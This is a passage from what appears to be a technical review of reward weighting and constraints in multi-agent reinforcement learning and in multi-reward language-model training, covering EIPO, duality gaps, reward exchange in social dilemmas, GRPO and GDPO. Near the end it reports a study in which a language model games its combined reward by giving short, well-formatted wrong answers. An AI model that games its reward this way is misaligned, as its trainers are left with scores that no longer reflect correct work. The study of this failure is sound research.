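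Training alternates between two stages. In one, the mixed policy plays and the algorithm uses its experience to improve the extrinsic policy. In the other, the extrinsic policy plays and the algorithm improves the mixed policy. Each stage lasts until its objective stops improving. Learning from the other policy's games saves data, but it works only if the two policies behave similarly. After improving the mixed policy, the algorithm updates the multiplier:

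α ← α − β × (J_E(π_M) − J_E(π_E))

α rises when the mixed policy scores lower than the extrinsic one, which gives curiosity less weight, and falls when the mixed policy scores higher. Chen and colleagues started α at 0.5 and used a step size β of 0.005 in every Atari game.

The first test of EIPO used a small maze with a goal at the top and objects in a corridor at the bottom. The objects kept appearing in new random places, so an agent with a fixed curiosity weight spent its time looking at them and did worse than an agent without curiosity. EIPO did better than both. Its multiplier fell for the first 500,000 steps, which encouraged exploration, and rose again after the agent found the goal.

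### Results in 61 Atari games

The main experiment used 61 Atari games, with at least five runs per method in each game. The curiosity reward was random network distillation (RND), which rewards an agent for observations on which one neural network cannot yet predict another's output. Chen and colleagues compared methods by their probability of improvement, the chance that a random run of one method scores higher than a random run of another in the same game, with ties counting as half.

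An agent with a fixed curiosity weight had a 0.49 probability of beating one trained on task reward alone, which is about even. With EIPO, the probability was 0.65 (95% confidence interval 0.62 to 0.67). EIPO also had a 0.59 probability of beating an agent whose curiosity weight decayed on a fixed schedule. These figures measure how often a method wins but not by how much, so the table gives mean scores for four of the games.

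| Game | Task reward only | Fixed weight | Fixed weight, normalised | Decaying weight | EIPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 0 | 2,280 | 2,500 | 2,217 | 2,485 |
| James Bond | 13,416 | 3,972 | 13,474 | 12,322 | 15,352 |
| Star Gunner | 21,036 | 16,395 | 16,885 | 32,326 | 50,798 |
| Gopher | 5,544 | 13,036 | 2,860 | 11,035 | 4,929 |

The normalised version rescales the extrinsic rewards by a running measure of their spread. EIPO and the decaying weight use the same rescaling, so they are better compared with the third column of scores. In James Bond, rescaling alone undid the harm from curiosity. EIPO did not always keep the benefits of curiosity, and in Gopher it scored much lower than the original fixed weight.

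Another baseline kept the mixed and extrinsic policies similar but did not constrain the score. Measured against task reward alone, it did no better than the normalised fixed weight, which suggests that the constraint explains much of EIPO's advantage.

Chen and colleagues also tried five fixed weights in each of six games. The weight at which curiosity and game points were about equally large was 388 in Enduro but 5 in Venture. Even after adjusting for scale, no relative weight worked in all six games. Making the two rewards about equal helped a lot in James Bond but hurt in Yars' Revenge. EIPO did better than even the fixed weights tuned for each game, probably because the best balance changes during training. Its multiplier rose in most games, consistent with a decay schedule, but fell in some. In Carnival, the score jumped near the end of training as the multiplier fell.

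The gains were less consistent when Chen and colleagues replaced RND with another curiosity reward, ICM, and kept the same starting multiplier and step size. In Kaboom, the screen flashes when the agent dies, so dying earned it a large curiosity reward. EIPO narrowed the resulting performance gap, but it still did poorly in Enduro because the relative weight on curiosity, 1/(1 + α), can approach zero but never reach it. Since α cannot be negative, the weight also cannot exceed the designer's original scale for curiosity. EIPO removes much of the tuning, but a designer who changes the intrinsic reward may have to choose new settings.

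### From curiosity to social rewards

Chen and colleagues suggest using EIPO for other auxiliary rewards. It could suit a social reward that only helps agents find an outcome they would all prefer. In the Stag Hunt, for instance, a hunter whose partner also hunts the stag gives up nothing by caring about the partner.

In a social dilemma, the same constraint would rule out cooperation. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, a player facing a cooperator earns 3 by cooperating and 5 by defecting, so a rule that the social reward must not reduce a player's own reward excludes cooperating. Suppose the social reward is the other player's payoff, with a weight of 1/(1 + α) relative to the player's own, where α is the constraint's multiplier. EIPO starts with α = 0.5, which gives a weight of exactly 2/3, the threshold for cooperation in this game. Because cooperating earns 2 points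 less than defecting, the multiplier would then rise, lowering the weight, and the players would go back to defecting.

The constraint therefore has to apply to something other than each agent's best selfish return, such as the group's total. Suppose an algorithm requires the two players' total to be at least 5.5 and applies the multiplier update to the social weight w, with a step size of 0.1. At w = 0 both players defect and earn a total of 2, so w rises to 0.35. The game is now Chicken, in which one player cooperates and the other defects for a total of 5, so w rises by only 0.05 per update. After eight updates in all, w reaches 0.70 and both players cooperate, earning a total of 6. Because this exceeds 5.5, the next update lowers w to 0.65, and one of them defects again.

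The weight keeps alternating between 0.65 and 0.70, and the average total is exactly 5.5. The algorithm has come close to the threshold of 2/3 without a sweep, but the players cooperate fully only half the time. A designer could stop the updates and keep w = 0.70. Requiring a total of 5 instead would have stopped w at 0.30, with one player earning 5 and the other nothing.

The designer can prevent such exploitation by maximising the total while guaranteeing each agent a minimum. A minimum of 1 would exclude the outcome in which one player gets nothing. In Gallego's version of Cleanup, a minimum of zero would have ruled out the programs whose worst-off agents ended with about −200. The designer still has to decide what each agent is entitled to.

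Ivanov, Zisman and Chernyshev (2023), in *Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, base the minimum on what an agent could get by acting alone. They add a mediator, a program that acts for any agent that agrees to it. In their Prisoner's Dilemma, players each earn 2 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 7 and the cooperator loses 5. The mediator cooperates if both players have handed over control and defects otherwise. A player who hands over control therefore earns 2 if the other player also does, 0 if the other defects, and 7 if the other cooperates without using the mediator. This is never worse than defecting, so selfish players can safely agree. Without a mediator, a fixed social weight would have to exceed 5/7 to make cooperation dominant.

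In longer games, the mediator has to learn what to do. Ivanov and colleagues train it to maximise the total return of the agents it represents, using Lagrange multipliers to apply the constraint that joining must be worthwhile for each of them. When they trained a mediator without this constraint, agents sometimes refused to join. The mediator did better when agents had to commit for several steps at a time.

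A minimum on an agent's return usually applies to the whole episode. Li and Azizan (2024) note in *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Convergence to Generalized Nash Equilibrium* that most constrained methods limit only the accumulated cost, with no guarantee at each moment. In Cleanup, an agent could therefore meet its minimum even if it went without apples for most of the episode.

### When weights and constraints give the same solution

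A multiplier algorithm always trains agents on some weighted sum, so it can fail if no weighted sum leads to the desired behaviour. The duality gap measures this problem. For each λ, the highest value of the Lagrangian is an upper bound on the best return that meets the constraint, and the gap is the lowest of these bounds minus that return. In the cleaning example, the bound is 10 − 8λ + 4λ². Its minimum is 6, at λ = 1. The agent's own return is also 6 when it meets the constraint, so the gap is zero.

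*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) proves that the gap is always zero for a single agent if rewards are bounded and Slater's condition holds. This is because an agent can mix policies. If one policy earns returns of 10 and 0 on two objectives and another earns 0 and 10, an agent that tosses a coin at the start to choose between them earns 5 and 5 on average. A single policy that randomises its actions can achieve the same averages. Because mixing can achieve any returns between those of two policies, every best trade-off maximises some weighted sum of the objectives. Weights and required levels then describe the same set of trade-offs, although it is hard to predict which weight corresponds to which level.

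With neural networks, the gap can be slightly above zero, but Paternain and colleagues show that it becomes small if the network is flexible enough. The result also depends on the agent having a single, fixed environment. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives an example where the gap is positive even with one agent, because the agent must prepare for several possible environments.

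A zero duality gap does not guarantee that training on the right weights will produce the right policy. Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, show this with an agent that moves between a base and two sites. From the base it must go to one of the sites, and from a site it can stay or return to the base. It has to spend at least a third of its time at each site and as much of the rest as possible at the base. The agent can solve the problem by choosing between its two available moves at random, which leads it to spend a third of its time in each place.

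If the agent earns 1 per step at the base and λ_1 or λ_2 per step at the sites, no fixed weights reliably lead it to the solution. When both weights are below 1, it does best by returning to the base every second step, which leaves too little time for the sites. When either weight is above 1, it does best by staying at the site with the higher weight. When both equal 1, every policy earns 1 per step, so the agent has no reason to visit both sites.

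Calvo-Fullana and colleagues therefore keep updating the multipliers after training. The agent observes the current multipliers and has learned what to do for each combination. When it has spent too little time at one site, that site's multiplier rises and the agent goes there. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that the agent will meet its requirements in the long run and come close to the best possible return. A fixed weighted sum gave agents in Cleanup no reason to take turns, but weights that change over time could in principle keep them taking turns cleaning.

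### Agents that randomise independently

When several agents each choose their own actions, they may be unable to mix policies in the way the zero-gap proof requires. Chen, Huang and Zhou (2024), in *On the Duality Gap of Constrained Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, give an example with two agents that repeatedly choose 0 or 1. They earn a reward of 1 whenever they match and nothing when they don't. One constraint requires them to match on 0 some of the time, and another requires them to match on 1 some of the time. If the agents choose 0 with probabilities p and q, the discounted problem is

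maximise 2pq + 2(1 − p)(1 − q)

subject to 2pq ≥ 1/8 and 2(1 − p)(1 − q) ≥ 1/8

If the agents could share a coin toss, they would always match, meet both constraints and earn 2. If they randomise independently, they sometimes fail to match and can earn at most 1.25, with p = q = 1/4 or p = q = 3/4. The lowest upper bound from the Lagrangian is still 2, so the duality gap is 0.75.

A multiplier algorithm cannot settle on either solution. Whenever one constraint has a higher multiplier than the other, the agents earn the most by always matching on that constraint's number. Suppose both agents start by choosing 0 and the step size is 0.1. They never match on 1, so the multiplier for the constraint on matching on 1 rises from 0 to 0.0125. Both agents then switch to 1, which raises the other constraint's multiplier and returns the first multiplier to 0. They keep switching together between 0 and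 1, and each policy violates one of the constraints.

Averaged over time, however, the switching agents satisfy both constraints and earn 2. The changing multipliers replace the shared coin toss. This works if the constraints apply to long-run averages and the agents keep receiving the same multipliers after training. If the designer stops training and uses the latest policy, the agents will violate one of the constraints.

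Chen, Huang and Zhou prove that a multiplier algorithm's shortfall in return shrinks towards zero with more training, but their guarantee still allows constraint violations proportional to the duality gap. They also propose an algorithm without multipliers, which reduces the violation when the agents violate a constraint and otherwise improves the return. This algorithm comes close to the best independent solution in this example. In another example, it never satisfies the constraint, while the multiplier algorithm finds the best policy in one step.

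Alatur, Ramponi and colleagues show that the gap can also arise when agents have different interests, in constrained Markov potential games, where a single function tracks how each agent's return changes when that agent changes its policy. They instead solve a constrained problem for one agent at a time and make the change that brings the largest improvement. They prove that this method reaches an equilibrium in games small enough to list every state.

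The difficulty matters for tasks such as cleaning, where often only a few agents should work at once. If five agents each independently clean with probability 0.2, exactly one of them cleans only 41 per cent of the time. *Action-Graph Policies* (2026) proves that independent policies cannot reproduce a random choice in which exactly one agent acts, and lets agents condition their actions on each other's.

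### Dividing a penalty among agents

A shared constraint leaves open which agents should change their behaviour to meet it. Cao, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Who Bears the Burden?*, propose a method called LiRA, which learns how to divide the penalty. Each agent learns from

own reward − N × λ × ρ_i × shared cost

where N is the number of agents and ρ_i is agent i's share of the penalty. The shares add up to 1, so equal shares give every agent the ordinary penalty of λ times the cost. The multiplier rises whenever the total cost exceeds its budget. Under conditions that rule out neural networks, Cao and colleagues prove that changing the shares can raise total reward while the cost stays exactly at its budget.

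To choose the shares, LiRA trains eight temporary copies of the agents for two updates each and estimates how the shares affect their total reward. It then adjusts the shares, discards the copies and trains the real agents for ten updates. This lookahead is similar to LIO's, but LiRA divides an existing penalty instead of creating new rewards.

Cao and colleagues tested LiRA on energy use in three buildings (CityLearn), stock control for 400 products (MABIM), Harvest with seven agents, and driving with four cars (MetaDrive). The table compares LiRA with equal shares. Total rewards are in thousands for CityLearn and millions for MABIM, and costs are in each task's own units. MABIM had a second constraint, which all methods met.

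| Task | Total reward, equal shares | Total reward, LiRA | Cost, equal shares | Cost, LiRA | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CityLearn | −16.87 | −14.51 | 28.44 | 28.73 | 28.76 |
| MABIM | −596.31 | −591.36 | 21.51 | 21.30 | 20.35 |
| Harvest | 42.73 | 50.27 | 33.24 | 36.82 | 68.00 |
| MetaDrive | 49.72 | 64.26 | 1.017 | 0.890 | 1.00 |

CityLearn is the clearest example of how the shares helped. Two of its three buildings were too cold, and the third tended to be too warm. LiRA gave the cold buildings shares of 0.395 and 0.387 and the warm one 0.218. All three used less electricity, and in the cold buildings this also made the temperature more comfortable. Using a separate multiplier for each building gave exactly the same result as equal shares, because the multipliers started at the same value, responded to the same total cost, and so stayed equal.

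The Harvest result is weaker evidence for dividing a penalty. The cost was about half the budget under every method, so the updates kept pushing the multiplier towards zero, and how a zero penalty is divided makes no difference. The higher reward could also be chance, since each method had three runs and the standard deviation for equal shares was 12.

LiRA replaces tuning the weight with tuning its own settings. In CityLearn, Cao and colleagues tried six combinations of these settings besides the one in the table, and the average cost exceeded the budget in all six. In three of them, the total reward was also lower than with equal shares. Halving the step size for the shares lowered the total reward to −20.67. The combination in the table was the best of seven, each tested on three seeds, so part of its lead may be luck.

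Other methods divide the constraint among the agents. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Task Offloading in Wireless Edge Networks* (2025) gives each agent its own limit, so agents can learn separately with an ordinary algorithm while a slower process handles the constraints. This simplifies training but requires a way to choose the individual limits.

### Choosing the threshold

A required level is easier to interpret than a weight, but to set it the designer needs to know what the agents can achieve. Cao and colleagues used validation data to set the budgets in MABIM, and their agents still exceeded one of the budgets. EIPO avoids this problem by training a second policy to estimate the highest possible score. For a group, a designer could similarly first train agents on the total reward and then require, say, 90 per cent of the return they achieve.

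Guo and colleagues' results in Cleanup show how this could go wrong. Agents trained on the total reward earned 970, so the requirement would be 873. Agents at w = 0.25 already earned 1,260, so a multiplier starting from zero would stop at or below roughly that weight. It would never reach w = 0.5, where agents earned 1,780, because the algorithm stops raising the multiplier once the requirement is met.

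Setting the requirement too high would be worse. If the designer required a return of 2,000, the multiplier would raise w past 0.5, and the return would start to fall. The shortfall would then grow, so the update would raise w further and lower the return again. The method assumes that putting more weight on a return increases it. This is true if agents find the best policy for every weight, but in Cleanup a high social weight also makes learning harder.

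A designer can look at the trade-offs before choosing a constraint level. *Coordination Graphs for Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains one model that works with different multipliers, then tests it at a range of them without retraining. The results show how much of the main objective the agents must give up for each level of the constraint, and the designer can choose from levels the agents have reached.

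## Measuring how much shared reward a game requires

The methods described so far adjust a weight until the agents score well or meet a requirement. Another approach treats the weight a game needs for cooperation as a property of the game, like its number of players, and tries to measure it. Willis and colleagues first calculated this weight for matrix games and later estimated it for Harvest and Cleanup.

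### Reward exchange

In reward exchange, each of n agents keeps a share s of its own reward and divides the rest equally among the others. Agent i therefore learns from

s × own reward + (1 − s)/(n − 1) × sum of the others' rewards

At s = 1 the agents are selfish, and at s = 1/n each gets an equal part of the group's total reward. The equivalent weight on each co-player's reward is w = (1 − s)/((n − 1)s). The agents agree on s before the game starts, whereas D3C agents keep adjusting their shares.

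To calculate the self-interest level, s*, the largest share that still leaves cooperation dominant, suppose cooperating costs an agent g and gives the others b in total. After the exchange, cooperating changes the agent's reward by

−s × g + (1 − s)/(n − 1) × b

which is positive if

s < b / (b + (n − 1) × g)

Both g and b can depend on what the others do, so s* is the lowest value of this fraction across all the situations in which cooperating is costly. Willis and colleagues define a social dilemma as a game in which cooperating always raises the group's total, so b is larger than g and the fraction is always above 1/n. Cooperating has a cost in at least one situation, which puts the fraction below 1 there, so s* lies between 1/n and 1. In terms of w, the condition is w > g/b.

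In the public goods game, each of n players has one dollar and can put any part of it into a pool. The pool is worth k times what the players put in, with k between 1 and n, and they share it equally. A dollar contributed returns k/n to every player, including the contributor. The contributor's net cost is g = 1 − k/n, and the others gain b = (n − 1)k/n. After the exchange, contributing changes a player's reward by

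−s(1 − k/n) + (1 − s)k/n = k/n − s

so it pays when s is below k/n. With n = 4 and k = 2, players can keep up to half of their rewards, which corresponds to w = 1/3. A contributor loses 50 cents and three others gain 50 cents each, so counting their gains at one third exactly offsets the loss.

With 40 players and the same k, s* falls to 0.05, but the equivalent w rises only from 0.33 to 0.49. Most of the fall in s* comes from splitting the shared part among more players. When two games have different numbers of players, w is the better measure for comparing them.

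Cooperation can also increase in stages as s falls. Suppose the pool triples the first 50 cents from each of four players but only doubles the rest. Players then contribute 50 cents when s is between 0.5 and 0.75, and the whole dollar when s is below 0.5.

### The selfishness level

The idea comes from the game theorists Krzysztof Apt and Guido Schäfer. In *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games*, they add α times the group's total payoff to each player's own payoff and look for the smallest α that makes an outcome with the highest total an equilibrium. In a finite game, this α depends on how much a player gains by leaving such an outcome, divided by how much the total falls. The total includes the player's own payoff, so w = α/(1 + α). For the public goods game, they obtain α = (1 − k/n)/(k − 1). With n = 4 and k = 2, α is 0.5, which again gives w = 1/3.

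The table compares the two measures in three games that Willis and colleagues analysed.

| Game | Payoffs (T, R, P, S) | s* | Equivalent w | Selfishness level α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 4, 3, 1, 0 | 3/4 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Chicken | 4, 3, 0, 1 | 2/3 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Stag Hunt | 3, 4, 1, 0 | 2/3 | 1/2 | 0 |

The measures agree in the first two games but differ in the Stag Hunt. There, α is zero because mutual hunting is already an equilibrium, but a player that expects its partner to forage will hunt only if w exceeds 1/2.

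Some games have no finite selfishness level. In one of Apt and Schäfer's examples, each player takes a fraction of a common resource and earns that fraction times whatever part of the resource remains unused. The players' total payoff is highest when they together take half. A player that takes slightly more gains in proportion to the extra amount, while the group's loss grows only with the square of that amount. So at any finite α, a player still benefits from taking a small enough extra amount.

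Yet a moderate weight achieves nearly the best total. At w = 0.5, two players together take 57 per cent of the resource and earn 98 per cent of the highest possible total, compared with 89 per cent for selfish players. When cooperation is a matter of degree, as it usually is in Markov games, an exact threshold can therefore make a game look much harder than it is.

### Unequal shares

Equal exchange can waste reward on agents that don't need an incentive. Willis and colleagues illustrate this with three players in a ring. Each player can cooperate, which gives 3 points to the next player, or defect, which earns 1 point for itself. Under equal exchange, s* is 3/5, because half of what each player gives away goes to a player whose choices don't affect the giver. If each player passes reward only to the neighbour it depends on, each can keep 3/4 of its reward.

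The general self-interest level extends the measure to such unequal arrangements. It is the largest share that every player can be sure of keeping under an arrangement that makes cooperation dominant. In a ring of seven players it is still 3/4, while s* drops to 1/3. When every player affects all the others equally, unequal shares do not improve on equal ones.

Willis and colleagues find the best arrangement by linear programming, with one constraint for each player and each combination of the others' choices. A seven-player game therefore has 448 constraints. A laptop took 86 seconds to solve a game with 17 players, and each additional player roughly tripled the time.

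Unequal shares can also determine which players cooperate and which defect. In another three-player game, the total reward is highest when exactly two players cooperate. Equal exchange treats all players alike, so it cannot make defecting best for one player and cooperating best for the other two. Unequal exchange can, but the player who keeps the least must then give up 8/11 of its reward and keep only 3/11. Cleanup requires a similar division of work.

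### Estimating the level by training agents

Nobody can list the payoffs of every policy in a Markov game, so *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2025) estimated s* by training agents. The researchers used three games from Melting Pot: Commons Harvest and Clean Up, each with seven agents, and Externality Mushrooms, with five. Each agent had its own network and learned with PPO, and the researchers repeated the procedure with five random seeds.

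Training began with a single agent, and selfish agents joined one at a time so that the agents could learn the basics of the game before dealing with a full group. In Harvest, groups of two to four kept the apples growing in all five runs, but with five or more agents the return collapsed. In a larger group, an agent that picks an apple bears a smaller share of the loss from slower regrowth.

The researchers then introduced reward exchange and lowered s in nine stages. In the first stage, an agent valued its own reward 20 times as highly as a co-player's, and in the last it valued them equally. Each stage continued from the previous stage's policies and lasted 9,000 episodes, or 18 million game steps. The researchers started from selfish policies to make the test hard. If agents leave a selfish equilibrium and learn to cooperate, cooperation is probably attractive even when others defect.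 This is indirect evidence that cooperation is dominant, since the researchers could not check every policy.

Their estimate was the largest s at which the collective return was not statistically worse than at the best s. They counted a return as worse if its p-value was below 0.1 in Dunnett's test, which compares several averages with one reference and corrects for the number of comparisons. The table shows the mean returns, standard deviations and p-values near the threshold.

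| s | Equivalent w | Harvest return | p | Clean Up return | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.46 | 0.20 | 208 ± 231 | 0.01 | – | – |
| 0.33 | 0.33 | 295 ± 171 | 0.01 | 3646 ± 416 | 0.00 |
| 0.29 | 0.40 | 540 ± 45 | best | 4173 ± 374 | 0.06 |
| 0.25 | 0.50 | 510 ± 48 | 0.17 | 4613 ± 439 | best |
| 0.22 | 0.60 | 524 ± 30 | 0.27 | 4289 ± 674 | 0.20 |
| 0.18 | 0.75 | – | – | 4313 ± 504 | 0.17 |

The self-interest level is therefore between 0.29 and 0.33 in Harvest and between 0.25 and 0.29 in Clean Up. The lower end of each range is the value that worked, and it corresponds to a weight on each co-player's reward of 0.71/(6 × 0.29), or about 0.4, in Harvest and 0.75/(6 × 0.25), or 0.5, in Clean Up. Both weights are well below the 0.85 that random search selected for prosocial agents in other versions of these games.

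The large standard deviations in the first two Harvest rows suggest that some groups had recovered while others had not. At s = 0.29, all five groups had recovered. The change in Clean Up was more gradual because even the selfish agents did some cleaning. In one recorded group, three selfish agents cleaned at the start, left as soon as apples appeared, and came back only when the apples stopped growing. After training with reward exchange, one of the three cleaned full-time.

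That agent picks no apples, so its income depends on whether the exchange takes place. Suppose the six others pick 100 apples each. At s = 0.25, the cleaner receives 75 and each picker has 87.5 after the exchange. If the designer uses the same weight only in training and transfers nothing, the agents behave the same but the cleaner earns nothing.

### A game that turned out not to be a dilemma

In Externality Mushrooms, a red mushroom gives 1 point to the agent that eats it, a green one gives 2 points shared among all five agents, and a blue one gives 3 points shared among everyone except the eater. Reward exchange did not help, and the return fell slightly as s decreased, even though the game looks like a choice between selfishness and generosity.

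To find out why, Willis and colleagues mixed cooperative and selfish policies in every possible proportion and measured what each kind earned. Their definition of a dilemma requires that cooperating always raise the group's total, but the total was highest with one selfish agent among the five. Agents also generally earned more for themselves by choosing the cooperative policy. Eating a mushroom makes more of the same colour grow, so an agent that eats green mushrooms shares in the reward when others eat the new ones.

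This was hard to learn with PPO because the benefit arrives many steps later. Agents that started in the full group ate almost only red mushrooms and earned little. Agents that started alone did better, since a green mushroom is worth 2 points to a single player but only 0.4 to each of five. They learned to eat green mushrooms and kept doing so as the group grew. The low returns of agents that started in the full group therefore came from a learning problem rather than a conflict of interest. A designer who saw only those returns might have added a social reward for the wrong reason.

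Guo and colleagues found that sharing raised the return in their version of the game, from 232 for selfish agents to 415 at w = 0.5. Their comparison of policies also showed that agents had a motive to defect when others defect. But they did not introduce the agents gradually, so sharing may have raised the return partly by helping the agents discover the better mushrooms.

### Why the threshold did better than full sharing

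To check their estimates, Willis and colleagues took policies trained in the single-player game, put them directly into the full group, and trained them at four fixed values of s. Selfish agents did not learn to cooperate in either Harvest or Clean Up. Agents that shared all their rewards learned to cooperate, but agents at s* reached the highest returns in both games. Because these were new training runs, the result is less likely to be due to luck than the best result from a sweep.

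Willis and colleagues offer the same explanation that Guo and colleagues gave for Cleanup, that agents with some self-interest left can better tell which of their actions earned reward. If all seven agents pick the same number of apples, an agent's own apples make up 14 per cent of its training reward under full sharing and 29 per cent at s = 0.29. Neither group tested the explanation separately.

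Agents that kept slightly more of their own reward than s* also learned to cooperate in these runs, but more slowly. They could do so because they had no selfish habits to unlearn. The estimate is therefore the amount of sharing that gets a group out of a selfish equilibrium, and agents that have never been in one may need less. Willis and colleagues still recommend s*, since agents that share less might settle into selfish behaviour.

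### How far to trust the number

A measured self-interest level is easier to interpret than most reward weights. A designer can read it as the largest share of its own reward that an agent may keep, and in matrix games it doesn't change if every payoff rises by the same amount. It also gives the designer a reason for choosing a particular weight, which a sweep for the highest return does not.

Measuring how much shared reward a game requires still takes a sweep over values of s. For a seven-player game, the procedure has seven stages that add players and nine that lower s. Over five seeds, that makes 80 training stages and about 1.4 billion game steps. An ordinary sweep over the same nine values would need 45 stages of that length, and the designer could run them all in parallel.

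There may be a way to estimate s* with less computation. The researchers also mixed cooperative and selfish policies in Harvest and Clean Up, with 225 episodes for each proportion, to confirm that both games are dilemmas. The average rewards from these episodes show what an agent loses by cooperating and what the others gain, so they could be put into the formula for matrix games to estimate s*. This estimate would hold only for that pair of policies, but comparing it with the trained estimate would be a useful check.

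The exact threshold also depends on the statistical test. In Clean Up, s = 0.29 failed with a p-value of 0.06. It would have passed at the more common cut-off of 0.05, and the two games would then have had the same estimate. More seeds could also lower the estimate without any change in the game, because the test could detect smaller differences. In addition, each lower value of s came after more training, so some of the recovery in Harvest between s = 0.33 and s = 0.29 could be due to the additional 18 million steps. Holding a group at s = 0.33 for two stages would have tested this.

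Guo and colleagues used a simpler rule, choosing the smallest weight that reached 95 per cent of the best return. Applied to the returns in the table, this rule gives the same two values as Dunnett's test. In their own experiments, it gave w = 0.5 for Cleanup, which agrees with Willis and colleagues. For the open layout of Harvest, it gave full sharing, whereas Willis and colleagues found that 0.4 was enough. It gave 0.75 for two versions of Harvest with walls and 0.25 for a game in which agents mine ore together. The disagreement over Harvest may come from the map, the training procedure or both.

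The benchmark also falls short of the best possible behaviour. In Harvest, seven agents together never collected as much as one agent trained alone. Under full sharing, they would all have earned more if six had stood in a corner and let the seventh use the single-player policy. The estimate therefore shows how much sharing PPO agents need to do as well as PPO agents can, which may differ from how much the game requires.

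Using a single s also assumes that the agents are alike. In Harvest and Clean Up, they have the same abilities and start in random places, but a group with specialised roles may need different shares for different agents. Willis and colleagues propose a separate value for each type of agent. *The Importance of Credo in Multiagent Learning* uses a model in which each agent has separate weights for its own reward, its team's and the whole group's. With three weights, many combinations might be at the threshold for cooperation.

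If the agents belong to different owners, they also have to accept the agreement. Willis and colleagues note that accepting is not always rational. In Chicken, a player who expects the other to cooperate anyway can earn 4 by defecting, but only 3 under the exchange. The method also requires a common currency that all players value equally and some way to enforce the agreement.

Finally, s* is defined for the goal of maximizing the group's total reward. If the goal is instead to raise the lowest payoff, the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs 4, 3, 1 and 0 no longer meets Willis and colleagues' definition of a dilemma, because cooperating with a defector lowers the minimum from 1 to 0. With the logarithmic objective of Xu and colleagues, the threshold also depends on the constant that the designer adds to the payoffs before taking logarithms, so the designer has to choose that constant before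 measuring the threshold. In the same game, mutual cooperation becomes an equilibrium at w = 0.16 if the designer adds one point and at 0.28 if the designer adds ten, compared with 1/3 without logarithms.

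## Combining several rewards in language models and teams of agents

Developers of language models face a similar choice when they train one model on several rewards, such as rewards for a correct answer, the right format and a short response. They usually add the rewards using fixed weights, and poorly chosen weights can make the model worse at its main task. These weights guide learning and reflect the developers' priorities, but they don't have to make cooperation stable, because all the rewards go to the same model. Conflicts between agents can return when developers train several models as a team.

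### Comparing responses within a group

Many developers use an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The model writes a group of responses to each question, and the algorithm compares their rewards. If response j earns R_j, its advantage is

A_j = (R_j − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If all the responses to a question earn the same reward, the model learns nothing from that question.

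When there are several rewards, R_j is usually their weighted sum. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) shows that normalising this sum can hide differences between its parts. Suppose the model writes two responses, and each can earn two 1-point rewards. The table shows the second response's advantage, and the first's is the same number with the opposite sign.

| First response earns | Second response earns | GRPO | GDPO |
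|---|---|---|---|
| Neither reward | One reward | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Neither reward | Both rewards | 0.71 | 1.41 |
| One reward | Both rewards | 0.71 | 0.71 |

Under GRPO, earning both rewards counts no more than earning one, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the size of the gap. GDPO normalises each reward separately and then adds the results:

A = w_1 A_1 + w_2 A_2 + …

It finally normalises these sums over the whole batch of questions, which keeps their size steady but preserves the difference between 0.71 and 1.41.

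Normalising each reward separately also removes the effect of differences in scale. In one of Liu and colleagues' tasks, the reward for correctness ran from −3 to 3 and the reward for format from 0 to 1, so correctness could count for more in a plain sum even with equal weights. GDPO gives the two rewards the same spread within any group of responses where both rewards vary.

GDPO still loses some differences between responses, including one that Liu and colleagues present as preserved. In their example, three responses each earn 1 point, the first two from one reward and the third from the other. The normalised values are 0.58, 0.58 and −1.15 for one reward and the same numbers with opposite signs for the other, so at equal weights they add up to zero for each response.

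Under GRPO, normalisation can cancel a weight. Suppose four responses are all wrong, and two of them earn a style reward with a weight of 0.01. Those two get advantages of 0.87 and the other two get −0.87, the same as with a weight of 1. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) describes this effect for a reward that agents earn by predicting what they will observe next. GDPO applies the weights after normalising each reward, so a reward with a small weight still has a small effect relative to the other rewards in the batch.

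Liu and colleagues found that GDPO generally did better than GRPO. Over five runs, a small model's average accuracy at calling software tools was 32.8 per cent with GDPO and 30.2 per cent with GRPO. They also trained a model to solve mathematics problems in at most 4,000 tokens, which are short pieces of text. Its accuracy on AIME, a competition test, was 29.8 per cent before training, 23.1 per cent after GRPO and 29.4 per cent after GDPO. GDPO cut the share of overlong responses from 91.5 to 6.5 per cent with almost no loss of accuracy.

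The weights had little effect. With a larger model, lowering the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong AIME responses by at most 1.3 percentage points. Only a weight of 0.25 clearly relaxed the length limit, probably because keeping a response short is much easier than solving the problem.

Liu and colleagues gave the length reward only when the answer was correct. With GDPO, this raised AIME accuracy from 53.1 to 57.7 per cent, but it also raised the share of overlong responses from 0.2 to 12.3 per cent. Under this condition, lowering the weight on the length reward relaxed the length limit more predictably.

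### When the total rises and accuracy falls

*Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (Yuan, Fan and colleagues, 2026) shows that combining rewards with fixed weights can lead to reward hacking, where a model earns more reward without doing what the designer wants. Each reward was reasonable, and the problem came from adding them, whereas reward hacking usually happens because a reward measures the wrong thing.

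A language model trained on mathematics problems with equal reward weights on accuracy, format and length learned to write short, well-formatted wrong answers. Such an answer earns 2 of the 3 available points, while a correct answer that is too long and badly formatted earns 1. Between training steps 35 and 40, the average total reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973, while the accuracy reward fell from 0.258 to 0.090.

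This behaviour is hard to reverse once it becomes common. If every response in a group is wrong, they all receive an accuracy reward of zero, so the model cannot learn from that reward how to improve.

### Raising the weight of lagging rewards

Yuan and colleagues propose Adaptive Multi-Reward Projection (AMRP), which changes the weights during training. It keeps a smoothed average μ_i of each reward, its standard deviation σ_i, and the change Δ_i in the average since the last step. From these it calculates three factors:

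S_i = softplus(k_s × (μ̄ − μ_i))

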